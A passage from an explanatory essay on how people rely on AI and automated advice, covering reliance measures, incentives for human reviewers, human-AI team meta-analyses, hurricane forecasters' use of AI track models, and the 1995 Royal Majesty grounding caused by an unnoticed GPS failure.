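Ruth's relative AI reliance is 89 per cent (160 out of 180), and Martin's is 72 per cent. Her relative self-reliance is 50 per cent, and his is 38 per cent. Martin therefore overrides the model too often when it is right and too seldom when it is wrong, so telling him to trust it more, or to trust it less, would fix one fault and probably worsen the other. A person who always chose the right answer when the two differed would get 980 claims right. In the remaining 20, both answers are the same and wrong, so choosing between them can't help.

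These measures need the person's first answer, given before seeing the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments collected one, but an office that shows its staff the proposal straight away does not have it. Studies also define the terms differently. An older approach, which Raees and Papangelis found in ten of the experiments, counts every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, including cases in the bottom row of the table, where the advice changed nothing. Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited novices, so their scores provide little evidence about experienced caseworkers.

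### When checking pays

Before a caseworker can override anything, she has to decide whether to look into the file. A check is worth making if:

chance of an error × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose a ten-minute check costs the office £5 in wages and catches 60 per cent of errors, and each error does £500 of harm. The average check prevents £15 of harm if the model is wrong in 5 per cent of files, but only £3 if it is wrong in 1 per cent, so checking is worthwhile only in the first case. This assumes that the checker never changes a right answer to a wrong one. If she did so for one right answer in a hundred, the new errors would add almost £5 of harm per file, and checking the more accurate model would do more harm than good even if her time were free.

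An office with a better model should therefore check less, unless the remaining errors are very costly. But a better model also weakens the reviewer's incentive to check, even where the office badly needs the checks. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) analyses this for a reviewer whose effort nobody can observe and whose pay depends on whether the result is right. The machine errs with probability *p*, and a reviewer who makes an effort *e* catches an error with probability *q*(*e*). The result is then right with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)), compared with 1 − *p* if she makes no effort. Her effort raises her chance of earning a bonus by only *p* × *q*(*e*), so the bonus must be at least the cost of her effort divided by *p* × *q*(*e*). If the machine's error rate falls to a tenth of its former level, the bonus for the same effort has to rise tenfold.

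In an extreme case, a model errs once in 1,000 files and each error costs £100,000. A £5 check that catches 60 per cent of errors saves £60 on average, so the office wants every file checked. A reviewer who bears the £5 of effort herself would need a bonus of more than £8,300 for each correct file to make checking worthwhile, and she would collect it on nearly all of them. Yin and colleagues prove that when pay depends only on observed accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as errors become rarer, though more elaborate schemes may slow that growth.

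Bastani and Cachon described a version of this result in 2025 and called it the "human-AI contracting paradox". According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton's summary of their research, an organisation may rationally prefer a less reliable machine because it keeps people engaged, or may give up on human review and accept occasional failures.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Payments in the model can't fall below zero, which rules out fines, and the reviewer cares only about money and effort, whereas many salaried caseworkers check files because they think it is their job. But it is a good argument against paying reviewers for accuracy alone to keep them vigilant. Organisations can instead reward the checking itself. In the mathematical model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), such a reward makes workers less inclined to pass on a machine's output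 unchecked, although its effect varies with their abilities. Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for catching errors that the organisation has planted.

### From Meehl's clinicians to language models

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas long before machine learning. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and simple statistical rules had predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training or a return to crime. In almost all of them, the rules did at least as well as the clinicians. Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. The formula might give a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore that forecast. In 1989 Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued that clinicians who are free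 to depart from a formula too often think they have found an exception of this kind when they haven't.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to test whether people and AI together beat whichever of the two did better alone. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The paper compared performance using Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. The pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

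That average conceals two opposite results. Where the AI was better alone, adding a person made things worse than leaving the decision to the AI (*g* = −0.54). Where the person was better alone, the pair beat both of them (*g* = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy for different tasks:

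| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

By the formula at the start of this section, the hotel-review participants spoiled four more answers per hundred than they corrected, while the bird-watchers corrected 17 more than they spoiled. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on themselves. Their analysis did not test this, but it is plausible, since the hotel-review participants were hardly better than chance and probably had little idea which of their own answers were good.

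The overall figure of −0.23 may also be slightly too pessimistic. The better of two measured scores is sometimes higher because of luck, which makes the standard of comparison a little too high. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any particular office.

The experiments in the 2024 analysis ended just as generative AI was spreading. An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier set, and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Dropping outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to −0.20.

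Only 171 of the update's 1,955 results, about 9 per cent, come from experiments that also measured the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not whether people improve on the AI. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers carried out small audits. A second AI agent agreed with 83 per cent of the inclusion decisions made after full reading and found no wrong figures in a sample of 30 papers. The main result matches that of the earlier analysis, which did not rely on these agents, so it is somewhat less likely to be an artefact of their work.

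### Which cases to leave to a person

An average over all cases doesn't show which ones a person should decide. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online experiment in which participants judged whether statements were true or false. Some saw an AI's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. The estimates were calibrated, which means that about 90 per cent of the statements with an estimate of 90 per cent were true. When the AI was confident, participants did significantly worse than they would have done by simply following its estimates.

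Participants relied too little on the AI. Agarwal and colleagues attributed this almost entirely to overconfidence, because participants gave the AI's estimate about the right weight but gave their own impressions too much. In an earlier study, Agarwal and others had instead attributed underreliance to too little confidence in the AI, so the cause may differ between tasks. Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident, but this only slightly reduced the quality of their own evidence.

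A person needs very strong evidence to overrule a confident estimate. If a calibrated AI gives its answer a 95 per cent chance of being right, the odds start at 95 to 5, so the person needs evidence that is more than 19 times as likely if the AI is wrong as if it is right. At 60 per cent, evidence that is a little more than 1.5 times as likely is enough. A vague feeling that something is off may therefore justify overruling the 60 per cent estimate but not the 95 per cent one.

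The best policy in the experiment let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and gave people the rest, along with its estimates. This was significantly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything, but hiding the estimates from people made no measurable difference. Nearly all of the gain came from dividing the cases between people and the AI rather than having both work on the same case.

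The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026. With the newer model, the best policy would still give people some statements, but far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. No participants worked with the newer model, and the estimate assumes that people would respond to a given probability the same way whichever model produced it. Still, it illustrates how quickly a person's contribution to a task like this can shrink.

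An office where a person must formally make every decision can't let the AI decide the cases where its confidence is high. Under that restriction, the best policy was to show people the AI's estimate every time, which made them significantly more accurate than they were with no help. A simple three-level signal, such as "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", worked about as well as the exact probability.

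### Information that the model lacks

Ruth is right 80 per cent of the time and the model 90 per cent, yet she improves on it. She can do this because she is right in 80 of the 100 claims that the model gets wrong. If her 200 mistakes included all 100 of the model's, she would still be right 80 per cent of the time, but she could only make the model's answers worse. Her ability to improve on the model depends on whether she tends to be right where it is wrong and can recognise those cases.

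A person who overrules the model is most likely to be right if she has information that it lacks. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their experiment with one by Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in which people had only part of the information available to the AI. In that case, the AI alone would do better than any combination of the two. A caseworker, by contrast, may know that a local factory closed in March, so any wages it seems to have paid in May must be an error in the records. If this affects 15 of 1,000 claims and the model gets all 15 wrong, she can raise accuracy by 1.5 percentage points by correcting those and leaving the others alone.

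A person can make a decision worse by acting on information that seems new but is already in the model's score. If the model has raised a claim's score because the claimant's income is irregular, a caseworker who becomes more suspicious for the same reason counts the irregularity twice. This is an error even if she is right that irregular incomes go with mistaken claims. To avoid it, she has to know what went into the score, and a summary line with a proposed outcome usually doesn't show that.

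Recognising when to overrule the machine is the harder condition to meet, and Meehl's broken-leg example makes it look easier than it is. A broken leg is rare, visible and decisive, whereas most of what a caseworker knows about a claimant is none of these. Participants in the fact-checking experiment had useful knowledge of their own, but they lost accuracy on cases where the machine was confident because they couldn't tell how far to trust that knowledge.

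This is an argument for giving people particular parts of a task instead of asking them to review everything, but the evidence for it is still thin. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate sub-tasks to the person and the AI in advance, and their average gain (*g* = 0.22) could easily have been chance. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairs with some division of labour did better relative to the stronger partner working alone, but they warn that other features of those experiments could explain the result.

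### When people change as they use the machine

All these comparisons treat the person as fixed, but people adapt to a machine that advises them every day. They may come to accept whatever it proposes, grow tired of its alarms, or learn where it goes wrong. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of such tools dealt with this at all. They separate four effects on the quality of decisions at a given time:

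- The *global effect* compares people who have always had the machine's advice with people who have never had it.
- The *immediate effect* compares people who are getting the advice for the first time with people who have never had it.
- The *habituation effect* compares people who have always had the advice with people who are getting it for the first time.
- The *skilling effect* compares people who have just lost the advice after long use with people who never had it. A negative value indicates deskilling.

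The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. If a new tool at first raises accuracy by four percentage points and habituation later lowers it by three, a short trial would show a gain of four points even though the lasting gain is only one. A tool can also confuse people at first and help once they know its weaknesses, so an office that dropped it after a month would be making a mistake.

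A common kind of trial randomises single decisions, so that the same caseworker sees the model's proposal for some files and not for others. Each caseworker serves as her own comparison, but she gets less exposure to the model than she would if the office used it for every file. Suppose that the model is right 90 per cent of the time, and that full exposure would eventually make caseworkers 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it, whether or not it is right. In a yes-or-no decision, this would raise their accuracy by 16 points, because they would gain 18 where the model is right and lose 2 where it is wrong. A long trial that shows the proposal for half of the files would produce only half of this increase in agreement, so it would miss 8 of the 16 points.

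In this example, growing automation bias makes the trial underestimate the tool's benefit, because following a machine that is usually right raises average accuracy even when people do it blindly. Alert fatigue makes the trial overestimate the benefit, because people in the trial see fewer bad alerts than they would in full use and so keep heeding the good ones for longer.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising people instead of decisions. Some would always have the machine, some never, and others would start or stop using it at staggered times. The design lets researchers estimate all four effects without this bias, but it requires a larger trial. In their simulations of growing automation bias, the staggered design needed about 175 decision-makers to become more accurate overall than randomising single decisions when habit had a strong influence, and nearly 3,700 when the influence was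 weak. The design also assumes that colleagues don't affect each other's use of the machine, which would be hard to guarantee for caseworkers who share an office.

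## How far do hurricane forecasters now follow AI models?

Hurricane forecasters find out within days whether they were right to follow a machine. The United States National Hurricane Center forecasts the paths and strength of tropical storms in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. After each season, it publishes the errors in its own forecasts and in those of the main computer models. Since 2025, its forecasters have also consulted AI models. One of these, from Google DeepMind, has predicted storm paths more accurately than the Center's official forecasts.

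### Three hours to prepare a forecast

While a storm is active, specialists at the Center issue a forecast every six hours. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the Center's review of its 2025 season, describes the procedure. Each cycle begins at a fixed time, such as noon Universal Time, and the forecast goes out three hours later. Each forecast gives the position of the storm's centre and its highest sustained wind at eight future times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead.

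The forecaster first estimates where the storm is and how strong it is, often from measurements that disagree. For Iselle, a Pacific storm of August 2026, satellite estimates of the wind ranged from 50 to 67 knots (a knot is 1.15 mph), and the National Hurricane Center chose 60. Later, a satellite radar measured about 45 knots. The forecaster entered 50 because the radar tends to read low, according to *Tropical Storm Iselle Discussion Number 10* (National Hurricane Center, 2026).

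The specialist next consults forecasts from programs called *guidance models*. Some of the most important are *late models*, which finish too late for the official forecast. The American Global Forecast System (GFS), for example, finishes its noon run at about four o'clock, an hour after the official forecast has gone out. Software therefore smooths the track from the 6 a.m. run and shifts it to match the storm's actual noon position. If that run had the storm 20 miles too far west at noon, the software moves the track 20 miles east. The specialist gets the adjusted version in time, so it counts as an *early model*.

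Other guidance comes from *consensus aids*, which combine several models. Suppose one model puts landfall 60 miles west of a town and another puts it 40 miles east. A simple average puts it 10 miles west. If the second model has the better record and gets three-quarters of the weight, the combined forecast is 15 miles east. The Center's own aid, HCCA, weights models by past performance and tries to correct their usual biases.

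The specialist then decides which models best fit the storm and how to blend them, and publishes a discussion explaining why. In one forecast for Iselle, the National Hurricane Center moved the track to the left because the guidance had shifted that way, and placed it between HCCA and the DeepMind model. For Bertha, an earlier storm of 2026, DeepMind's forecasts were split between two outcomes. The National Hurricane Center stayed near its previous forecast of the storm's strength, which was in the middle of the guidance and closest to DeepMind's average. A forecast can therefore end up close to DeepMind's even if the forecaster didn't start from it.

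### Equations and past storms

A physics-based model starts from the current state of the atmosphere and solves equations to predict what comes next, which can take a supercomputer hours. An AI weather model starts from a similar snapshot but applies relationships learned from decades of past weather. Once trained, it can produce a forecast in minutes on a standard laptop, according to the Miami hurricane specialist Michael Lowry in Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

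Google DeepMind trained its model on a reconstruction of the world's weather back to 1940 and on an archive of hurricane tracks and wind speeds. Because each run takes little computing power, the model can produce up to 1,000 alternative forecasts of the same storm, compared with 50 in 2025. Forecasters call such a set an *ensemble* and often use its average, the ensemble mean.

Weather agencies have also built their own AI models. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one alongside its physics-based model. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the weather service's parent agency, estimates that the AI version of its global model uses 0.3 per cent of the computing resources of the physics-based version. The Center uses AI guidance from both agencies and from Google.

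The Center's science operations officer explains in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026) that the two kinds of model tend to make different errors, which is useful to forecasters. When the models disagree, forecasters learn something about how uncertain the forecast is.

### How the Center measures skill

Some storms are easier to forecast than others, so a small error does not always mean a good forecast. The Center therefore compares each forecast with a simple baseline. For tracks this is CLIPER5, which uses the storm's recent motion and the behaviour of past storms, and no information about the current atmosphere:

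skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

In the Atlantic in 2025, the official 48-hour position forecast was wrong by an average of 53.4 nautical miles, compared with 190.6 for the baseline. (A nautical mile is 1.15 ordinary miles.) Its skill, the percentage by which its error was smaller than the baseline's, was therefore 72 per cent. A forecast as accurate as the baseline has a skill of zero, and a less accurate one has negative skill.

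Skill scores can make two good forecasts look closer than they are. On the 48-hour forecasts that can be compared directly, the official forecast had a skill of 74 per cent and the DeepMind model 78 per cent. That is a gap of only four percentage points, but the model's average error was 16 per cent smaller.

### From Melissa to Isaias

The Center began using AI guidance in its operations in late June 2025, its operations chief, Dan Brown, told the news agency AFP (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, The Straits Times, 2026). That October, forecasters relied on it for Hurricane Melissa, whose path was hard to predict because the steering winds were weak and the models disagreed widely. Five days before the storm reached Jamaica, when its winds were only 40 knots, the Center forecast that they would rise to 125 knots, Category 4 on the five-step hurricane scale.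 Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* adds that Jamaica had nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall.

The National Hurricane Center first forecast that Melissa would reach Category 5 when it was an 80-mph Category 1 hurricane. The Center had never made such a forecast for a storm at that stage, and it relied largely on DeepMind's projections, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October with winds of 160 knots and killed 45 people there. Reinhart reports that the forecasters' predictions of the storm's strength had smaller errors than all of the guidance up to 96 hours ahead, so they had not simply copied the model.

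Forecasters used to raise a storm's predicted strength in steps as it grew, so their forecasts often lagged behind its actual strength. They have become bolder, and AI is only part of the reason. The Center's director, Michael Brennan, also cites the early forecasts of rapid strengthening for the 2024 hurricanes Helene and Milton, which were made before AI guidance entered operations. He also credits physics-based models and forecasters' own understanding of a storm's surroundings.

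In 2026 the Center added the DeepMind model to some of its consensus aids, which makes it harder to tell how much weight a forecaster gives the model. Suppose a consensus aid averages five models, including DeepMind's. A specialist who puts the track halfway between the aid and the DeepMind model gives that model 60 per cent of the weight, 50 directly and 10 through the aid, though she may think she is weighting the two equally. Agreement between the two is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the aid already includes the DeepMind model.

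The Center issued its first advisory on Hurricane Isaias on Tuesday 6 October 2026, before the storm had a name. From then on, it kept its forecast close to the DeepMind model's and predicted a Category 2 hurricane. Most physics-based models showed a weaker storm on a different track. Three days before landfall, ECMWF's model and the GFS still predicted landfall near Louisiana or Mississippi, while DeepMind's predicted it in Florida, according to Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026).

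In the article KSL carried, Brennan said the physics-based models had been inconsistent, while the AI models had changed less from one run to the next and had proved reliable so far. That record is a better reason to follow the AI models than their consistency, since a model can be consistently wrong. Brennan also said forecasters were comfortable with DeepMind's model partly because they knew its training data. The Center had worked with Google to train it on the Center's own final estimates of where past storms went and how strong they were.

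The public warnings were more cautious than the close match with one model might suggest. WLRN's *Isaias strengthens into the first hurricane of the Atlantic season* (2026) reported that on the Thursday the Center still described the models as somewhat divided over when Isaias would turn, and that its hurricane warning ran from Ocean Springs in Mississippi to the area around Mexico Beach in Florida. The warning covered a long stretch of coast on either side of the eventual landfall.

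Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, at 8:30 p.m. Central Time on Friday 9 October. Ynet's *First hurricane to hit US in two years* (2026) gives the Center's figure for its wind speed as about 105 mph, and WWNO's *Isaias makes landfall as Category 2 hurricane near Destin; widespread impacts continue* (2026) gives the same speed. That makes it a Category 2 hurricane, since Category 3 begins at 111 mph, but AFP wrote that it struck "as a major storm", which suggests Category 3 or higher.

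The confusion probably arose because Isaias was a Category 3 hurricane for much of Friday and weakened only hours before landfall (Scripps News, *Isaias weakens after Gulf Coast landfall, bringing flooding threat to South*, 2026). Early that day, the Center itself had expected a major hurricane at the coast. Its analysts review every storm after the season, so they could still revise the figure.

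The model predicted Isaias's path much better than its strength. According to Google, as reported by Infobae, it predicted the landfall position to within 60 kilometres from three days out. Brennan said that the official forecast of the storm's strength was 20 to 40 per cent more accurate than the model's. The forecasters seem to have relied on the model appropriately, following it where it was good and departing from it where they could do better.

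### The record against the official forecast

Cangialosi and colleagues compared the official forecasts with the guidance for the same storms and times. The figures below are average track errors in the Atlantic in 2025, in nautical miles:

| Hours ahead | Official forecast | DeepMind | HCCA | ECMWF physics-based model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 22.4 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 37.8 |
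| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 65.2 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 102.7 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 126.2 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 174.5 |

They conclude that the model "slightly outperformed" the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours. "Slightly" describes the 12-hour result fairly, but from 24 to 72 hours the model's errors were 15 to 18 per cent smaller. At 96 hours the two were almost equal, and at 120 hours the official forecast was a little better.

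Forecasters could see the model's track before they published their own. If they had copied it, their average 48-hour error would have been about eight nautical miles smaller. Judged by results alone, they relied on it too little in 2025. But they could not have known that a model in its first season would do so well, and copying it from the start would have been reckless.

The 2025 sample is also small. The comparison omits the season's first two storms because the model was not yet available, so the figures come from at most 11 storms. There were 59 forecasts at 120 hours, but many were made six hours apart for the same storm and were likely to have similar errors. A five-mile difference at that range is weak evidence for either side.

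The model's results in the eastern Pacific make luck a less likely explanation. It did about as well there as the official forecast up to 36 hours and better from 48 hours on, with a five-day error 22 per cent smaller. DeepMind researchers and Center forecasters studied more than 200 storms worldwide and reported in *Nature*, according to Infobae, that the model gave about one extra day of lead time, so a three-day forecast was as good as a two-day forecast had been.

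In 2026 the model's lead at long range grew. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, combined forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. In his figures, DeepMind's track error at five days was as much as 30 per cent lower than that of the official forecast, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The figures exclude Isaias, which formed a month later.

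Forecasters do better on intensity. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official forecast had smaller intensity errors than DeepMind's at four of the eight forecast times, larger errors at three, and the same error at 72 hours. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was better at all eight. Franklin's figures for 2026 show that the two were about equally accurate and that HCCA was more accurate than both.

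The 2025 figures for Atlantic tracks contradict Hogsett's statement, in the National Weather Service interview, that the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model. The statement is better supported over 2023 to 2025, when the official forecast was at least as good as the best established individual models in the Atlantic, but that comparison does not include DeepMind's model.

### What the forecasters add

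Forecasters can keep the official forecast steady when models' predictions are unstable. In September 2026, Hurricane Lowell's track shifted well to the east during the three days before it passed Hawaii, putting the state's westernmost islands at risk. DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast over the whole storm, but at first its predictions jumped from run to run. The official forecast moved east gradually, and Franklin thought it had settled on the correct track sooner.

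These two findings can both be true. An average error includes every forecast, while people in Hawaii cared mostly about where the storm would be when it came closest to them. Someone who has to order an evacuation would also prefer a forecast that shifts steadily in one direction to one that swings back and forth, even if the second is sometimes more accurate.

Suppose the model moves its landfall point 60 miles east in one run. A forecaster who moves 20 miles in each cycle catches up in the third forecast, 12 hours after the first, if the model stays where it is. If the next run returns to the original point, she has moved the public forecast only 20 miles unnecessarily. She delays deliberately, though her first move, with a weight of advice of one-third, could look like underreliance. Lowry notes that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency.

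It is unclear how large this advantage is over DeepMind's model. Cangialosi and colleagues found the official forecast steadier than the GFS, ECMWF's model and the main consensus aids over three years, but they did not compare it with DeepMind's model. Lowell is only one storm, and Brennan trusted the AI models on Isaias because they had changed less than the others.

Forecasters also use live data on the storm. Brown argues that a specialist, unlike an algorithm, studies aircraft and satellite measurements to work out a storm's current structure. This slightly overstates the difference, because DeepMind's model starts from an analysis of the current weather, but the error figures fit his point. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official 12-hour forecast of storm strength was wrong by an average of 6.1 knots and DeepMind's by 7.1. By 36 hours, DeepMind's model was slightly more accurate. The official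 forecast would lose its lead this way if the forecasters' advantage came from knowing the storm's current state, which matters less for longer forecasts.

Storm strength is hardest to forecast during *rapid intensification*, when winds rise by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. In Cangialosi and colleagues' comparison, the official forecasts from 2023 to 2025 correctly predicted a larger share of these cases in both oceans than the individual models and consensus aids did. For 2025, Lowry reports that DeepMind's ensemble was the best tool for predicting rapid intensification two to three days ahead but did poorly at shorter range.

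People can also improve a forecast by deciding what to measure, which they could not do if they only approved or rejected a machine's output. In September 2025 the models gave different tracks for the storm that became Imelda, partly because a stronger hurricane, Humberto, was close by. According to Reinhart, aircraft flew around both storms on the same flight for the first time, to collect more observations for the models.

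Forecasters also turn a track and a wind speed into warnings. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), a story from the American public broadcaster NPR, Brennan says that they use their expertise to translate the forecast into hazards, which is what the public most needs to know. The Center issues warnings about 36 hours before it expects dangerous winds or storm surge. Track errors do not measure this work, so a model's better track forecasts do not show that the Center could do without forecasters to prepare warnings. The value of the warnings is also not a reason for a specialist to redraw the model's track.

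### Good forecasts without known reasons

An AI model's good record on one task may not carry over to another. In 2025 ECMWF's AI model predicted hurricane tracks better than its physics-based counterpart, but the AI model's forecasts of storm strength had essentially no skill. A forecaster who relied on it for strength because it had done well on tracks would have badly underestimated many storms.

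Lowry attributes much of this failure to training models on coarse data with the aim of keeping errors small, which tends to produce forecasts that weaken hurricanes too quickly. As a simplified example, suppose a 100-knot wind will strike one of two neighbouring squares on a map, each equally likely, and the other will be calm. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 50 knots in both squares, which is only half the storm's peak wind. DeepMind reduced the problem by also training its model on the recorded peak winds of past hurricanes.

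ECMWF's physics-based model did badly on strength too. Its average error in 48-hour Atlantic forecasts was 24.3 knots, about 6 per cent more than the baseline's 22.9. In August 2026 the AI model's developers introduced a correction that cut its intensity error to a third in tests on the 2025 storms. But the correction applies only to the single forecast, not the ensemble, which professional forecasters use more.

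Forecasters knew of this failure because they could measure it over many storms. They have a much harder time telling whether a model is failing on the current storm. Lowry calls AI models a "black box" because nobody knows why they get a particular forecast right or wrong, and the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy told NPR that this makes forecasters "a little uncomfortable". Hogsett expects researchers to need a few more years to explain the models' results properly.

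Brennan's point about training data answers only part of this worry. The data can show that the model learned from suitable storms, but not why it turns tonight's storm towards Florida. If a forecaster knows that a physics-based model started with the storm in the wrong place, she has a reason to discount its track. Without such a reason, she has to judge the AI model's forecast by the model's past record, its agreement with other guidance and anything odd in the forecast itself.

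Forecasters can reasonably trust a well-tested model before anyone understands it, as long as the new storm resembles those it has forecast accurately. They already use consensus aids that weight models by their past errors, and those weights don't explain the weather either. DeepMind's model forecast Hurricane Melissa well, even though the storm tied the record for the strongest Atlantic landfall. That is mildly reassuring, but one extreme storm cannot show how the model would do on the next one.

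The AI models still depend on physics. DeepMind trained its model on a weather reconstruction from ECMWF, and each forecast starts from an ECMWF snapshot. Lowry therefore expects AI and physics-based models to continue side by side. The two are also not fully independent, because a mistake in the snapshot could cause errors in both.

### Automation bias or warranted trust?

Isaias does not show whether forecasters now suffer from automation bias. DeepMind's model was right about the path, so a forecaster who had weighed all the evidence would have produced much the same track as one who had copied the model.

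The wider evidence suggests that forecasters' trust in the model is warranted. They compare it with other models on every storm, and the 2025 figures suggest that they gave it too little weight on tracks rather than too much. They have also improved on its forecasts in areas where they are strong, as with the intensity of Melissa and Isaias. But this evidence all comes from a time when the model was new and people were still watching it closely. If it stays the best for ten years, they may check it less. Whether they would lose the ability to forecast without it is a separate question.

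The most informative cases are those in which the model was wrong. Infobae reports that the model did poorly on the track of Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific. If the official forecast followed the model even though aircraft data or other guidance indicated a different track, that would be evidence of automation bias, but not if forecasters lacked any information at the time that could have revealed the error.

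The Center could test this over many storms by measuring how far its official track moves from a consensus that excludes DeepMind's model towards DeepMind's own track. Suppose the two are 100 miles apart in each of 20 forecasts, and that DeepMind's is exactly right in 15 and the consensus in 5. Always following DeepMind gives an average error of 25 miles, and always following the consensus gives 75. A forecaster who always goes 80 per cent of the way towards DeepMind misses by 20 miles in 15 cases and by 80 in the other 5, an average of 35. If she goes 80 per cent of the way when DeepMind is right but only 30 per cent when it is wrong, her average falls to 22.5 miles, which is better than either source because she can partly tell when to trust each.

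As in the experiments, the test requires the specialist's own judgment first. The Center could ask for a short initial forecast based on the other evidence, although this would use some of the three hours. Or it could replay old storms in training and sometimes substitute an AI track that the aircraft data contradict. Specialists who noticed the contradiction and deviated from the track would show that their trust has limits. Those who followed it despite the contradiction would be making the same mistake as the students in the flight simulator.

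## What happens on a ship or an aircraft when the position display is wrong?

Hurricane forecasters compare several models of a storm's path, but a ship's officer usually sees a single position, shown as a symbol moving along a line on a chart. If the symbol is in the wrong place, the officer can only find out by checking it against another source, such as a radar echo, the depth of the water or a light on the shore.

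On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. Its officers believed they were 17 miles further east. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, blames the officers' overreliance on automation, but also poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course.

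### A loose cable and a one-second alarm

The ship got its position from a receiver for the satellite-based Global Positioning System (GPS). The navigator tested the equipment before departure and found it in "perfect" order. At 12:52 on 9 June, less than an hour after the ship left, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose. The signal returned briefly, then disappeared for good at 13:11. The cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it, but the NTSB could not determine what had pulled it loose.

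Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to *dead reckoning*. It calculated the ship's position from the last known one, using speed from the ship's log and direction from its compass. This method did not account for wind or current, and an east-northeasterly wind was pushing the ship west. The error grew to 17 miles in about 33 hours, an average of only half a mile an hour.

The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp, like a wristwatch alarm, and displayed the letters SOL and DR from then on. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them. The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, where the officer on watch could not easily see the small letters or hear the chirp. The installer could have connected a louder external alarm but had not. Every hour an officer copied the receiver's latitude and longitude onto a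 paper chart, apparently without noticing the letters on the same small screen.

### The alarm that compared a position with itself

The autopilot kept steering by the position the receiver reported. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to check for that mark. STN Atlas expected a receiver that had lost its satellite signal to send blank fields or stop sending. Raytheon, which made the receiver, expected any connected device to check the mark.

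The autopilot also had a loud alarm for bad positions, which sounded if the autopilot's own dead reckoning differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. This check could catch errors while the receiver had satellite signals, but once the cable came loose, both positions came from the same compass and speed log. If the ship travelled 14 miles in an hour and the wind pushed it half a mile west, both calculations put it 14 miles along its planned line and left out the half mile. The two positions agreed almost perfectly, so the alarm never sounded.

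The officers had learned to depend on this alarm. Earlier GPS faults had usually set it off and made the map jump about, so silence from the alarm and a steady map seemed to show that all was well. The NTSB calls this a *primary/backup inversion*, a term from Wiener and Curry (1980). People stop checking the main indicator, in this case the letters on the receiver, because a backup alarm has always alerted them. The NTSB had found the same pattern in a 1987 airliner crash in Michigan. The crew tried to take off with the aircraft wrongly configured, and apparently relied on a warning system instead of checking the flaps themselves.

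### What the officers could have used

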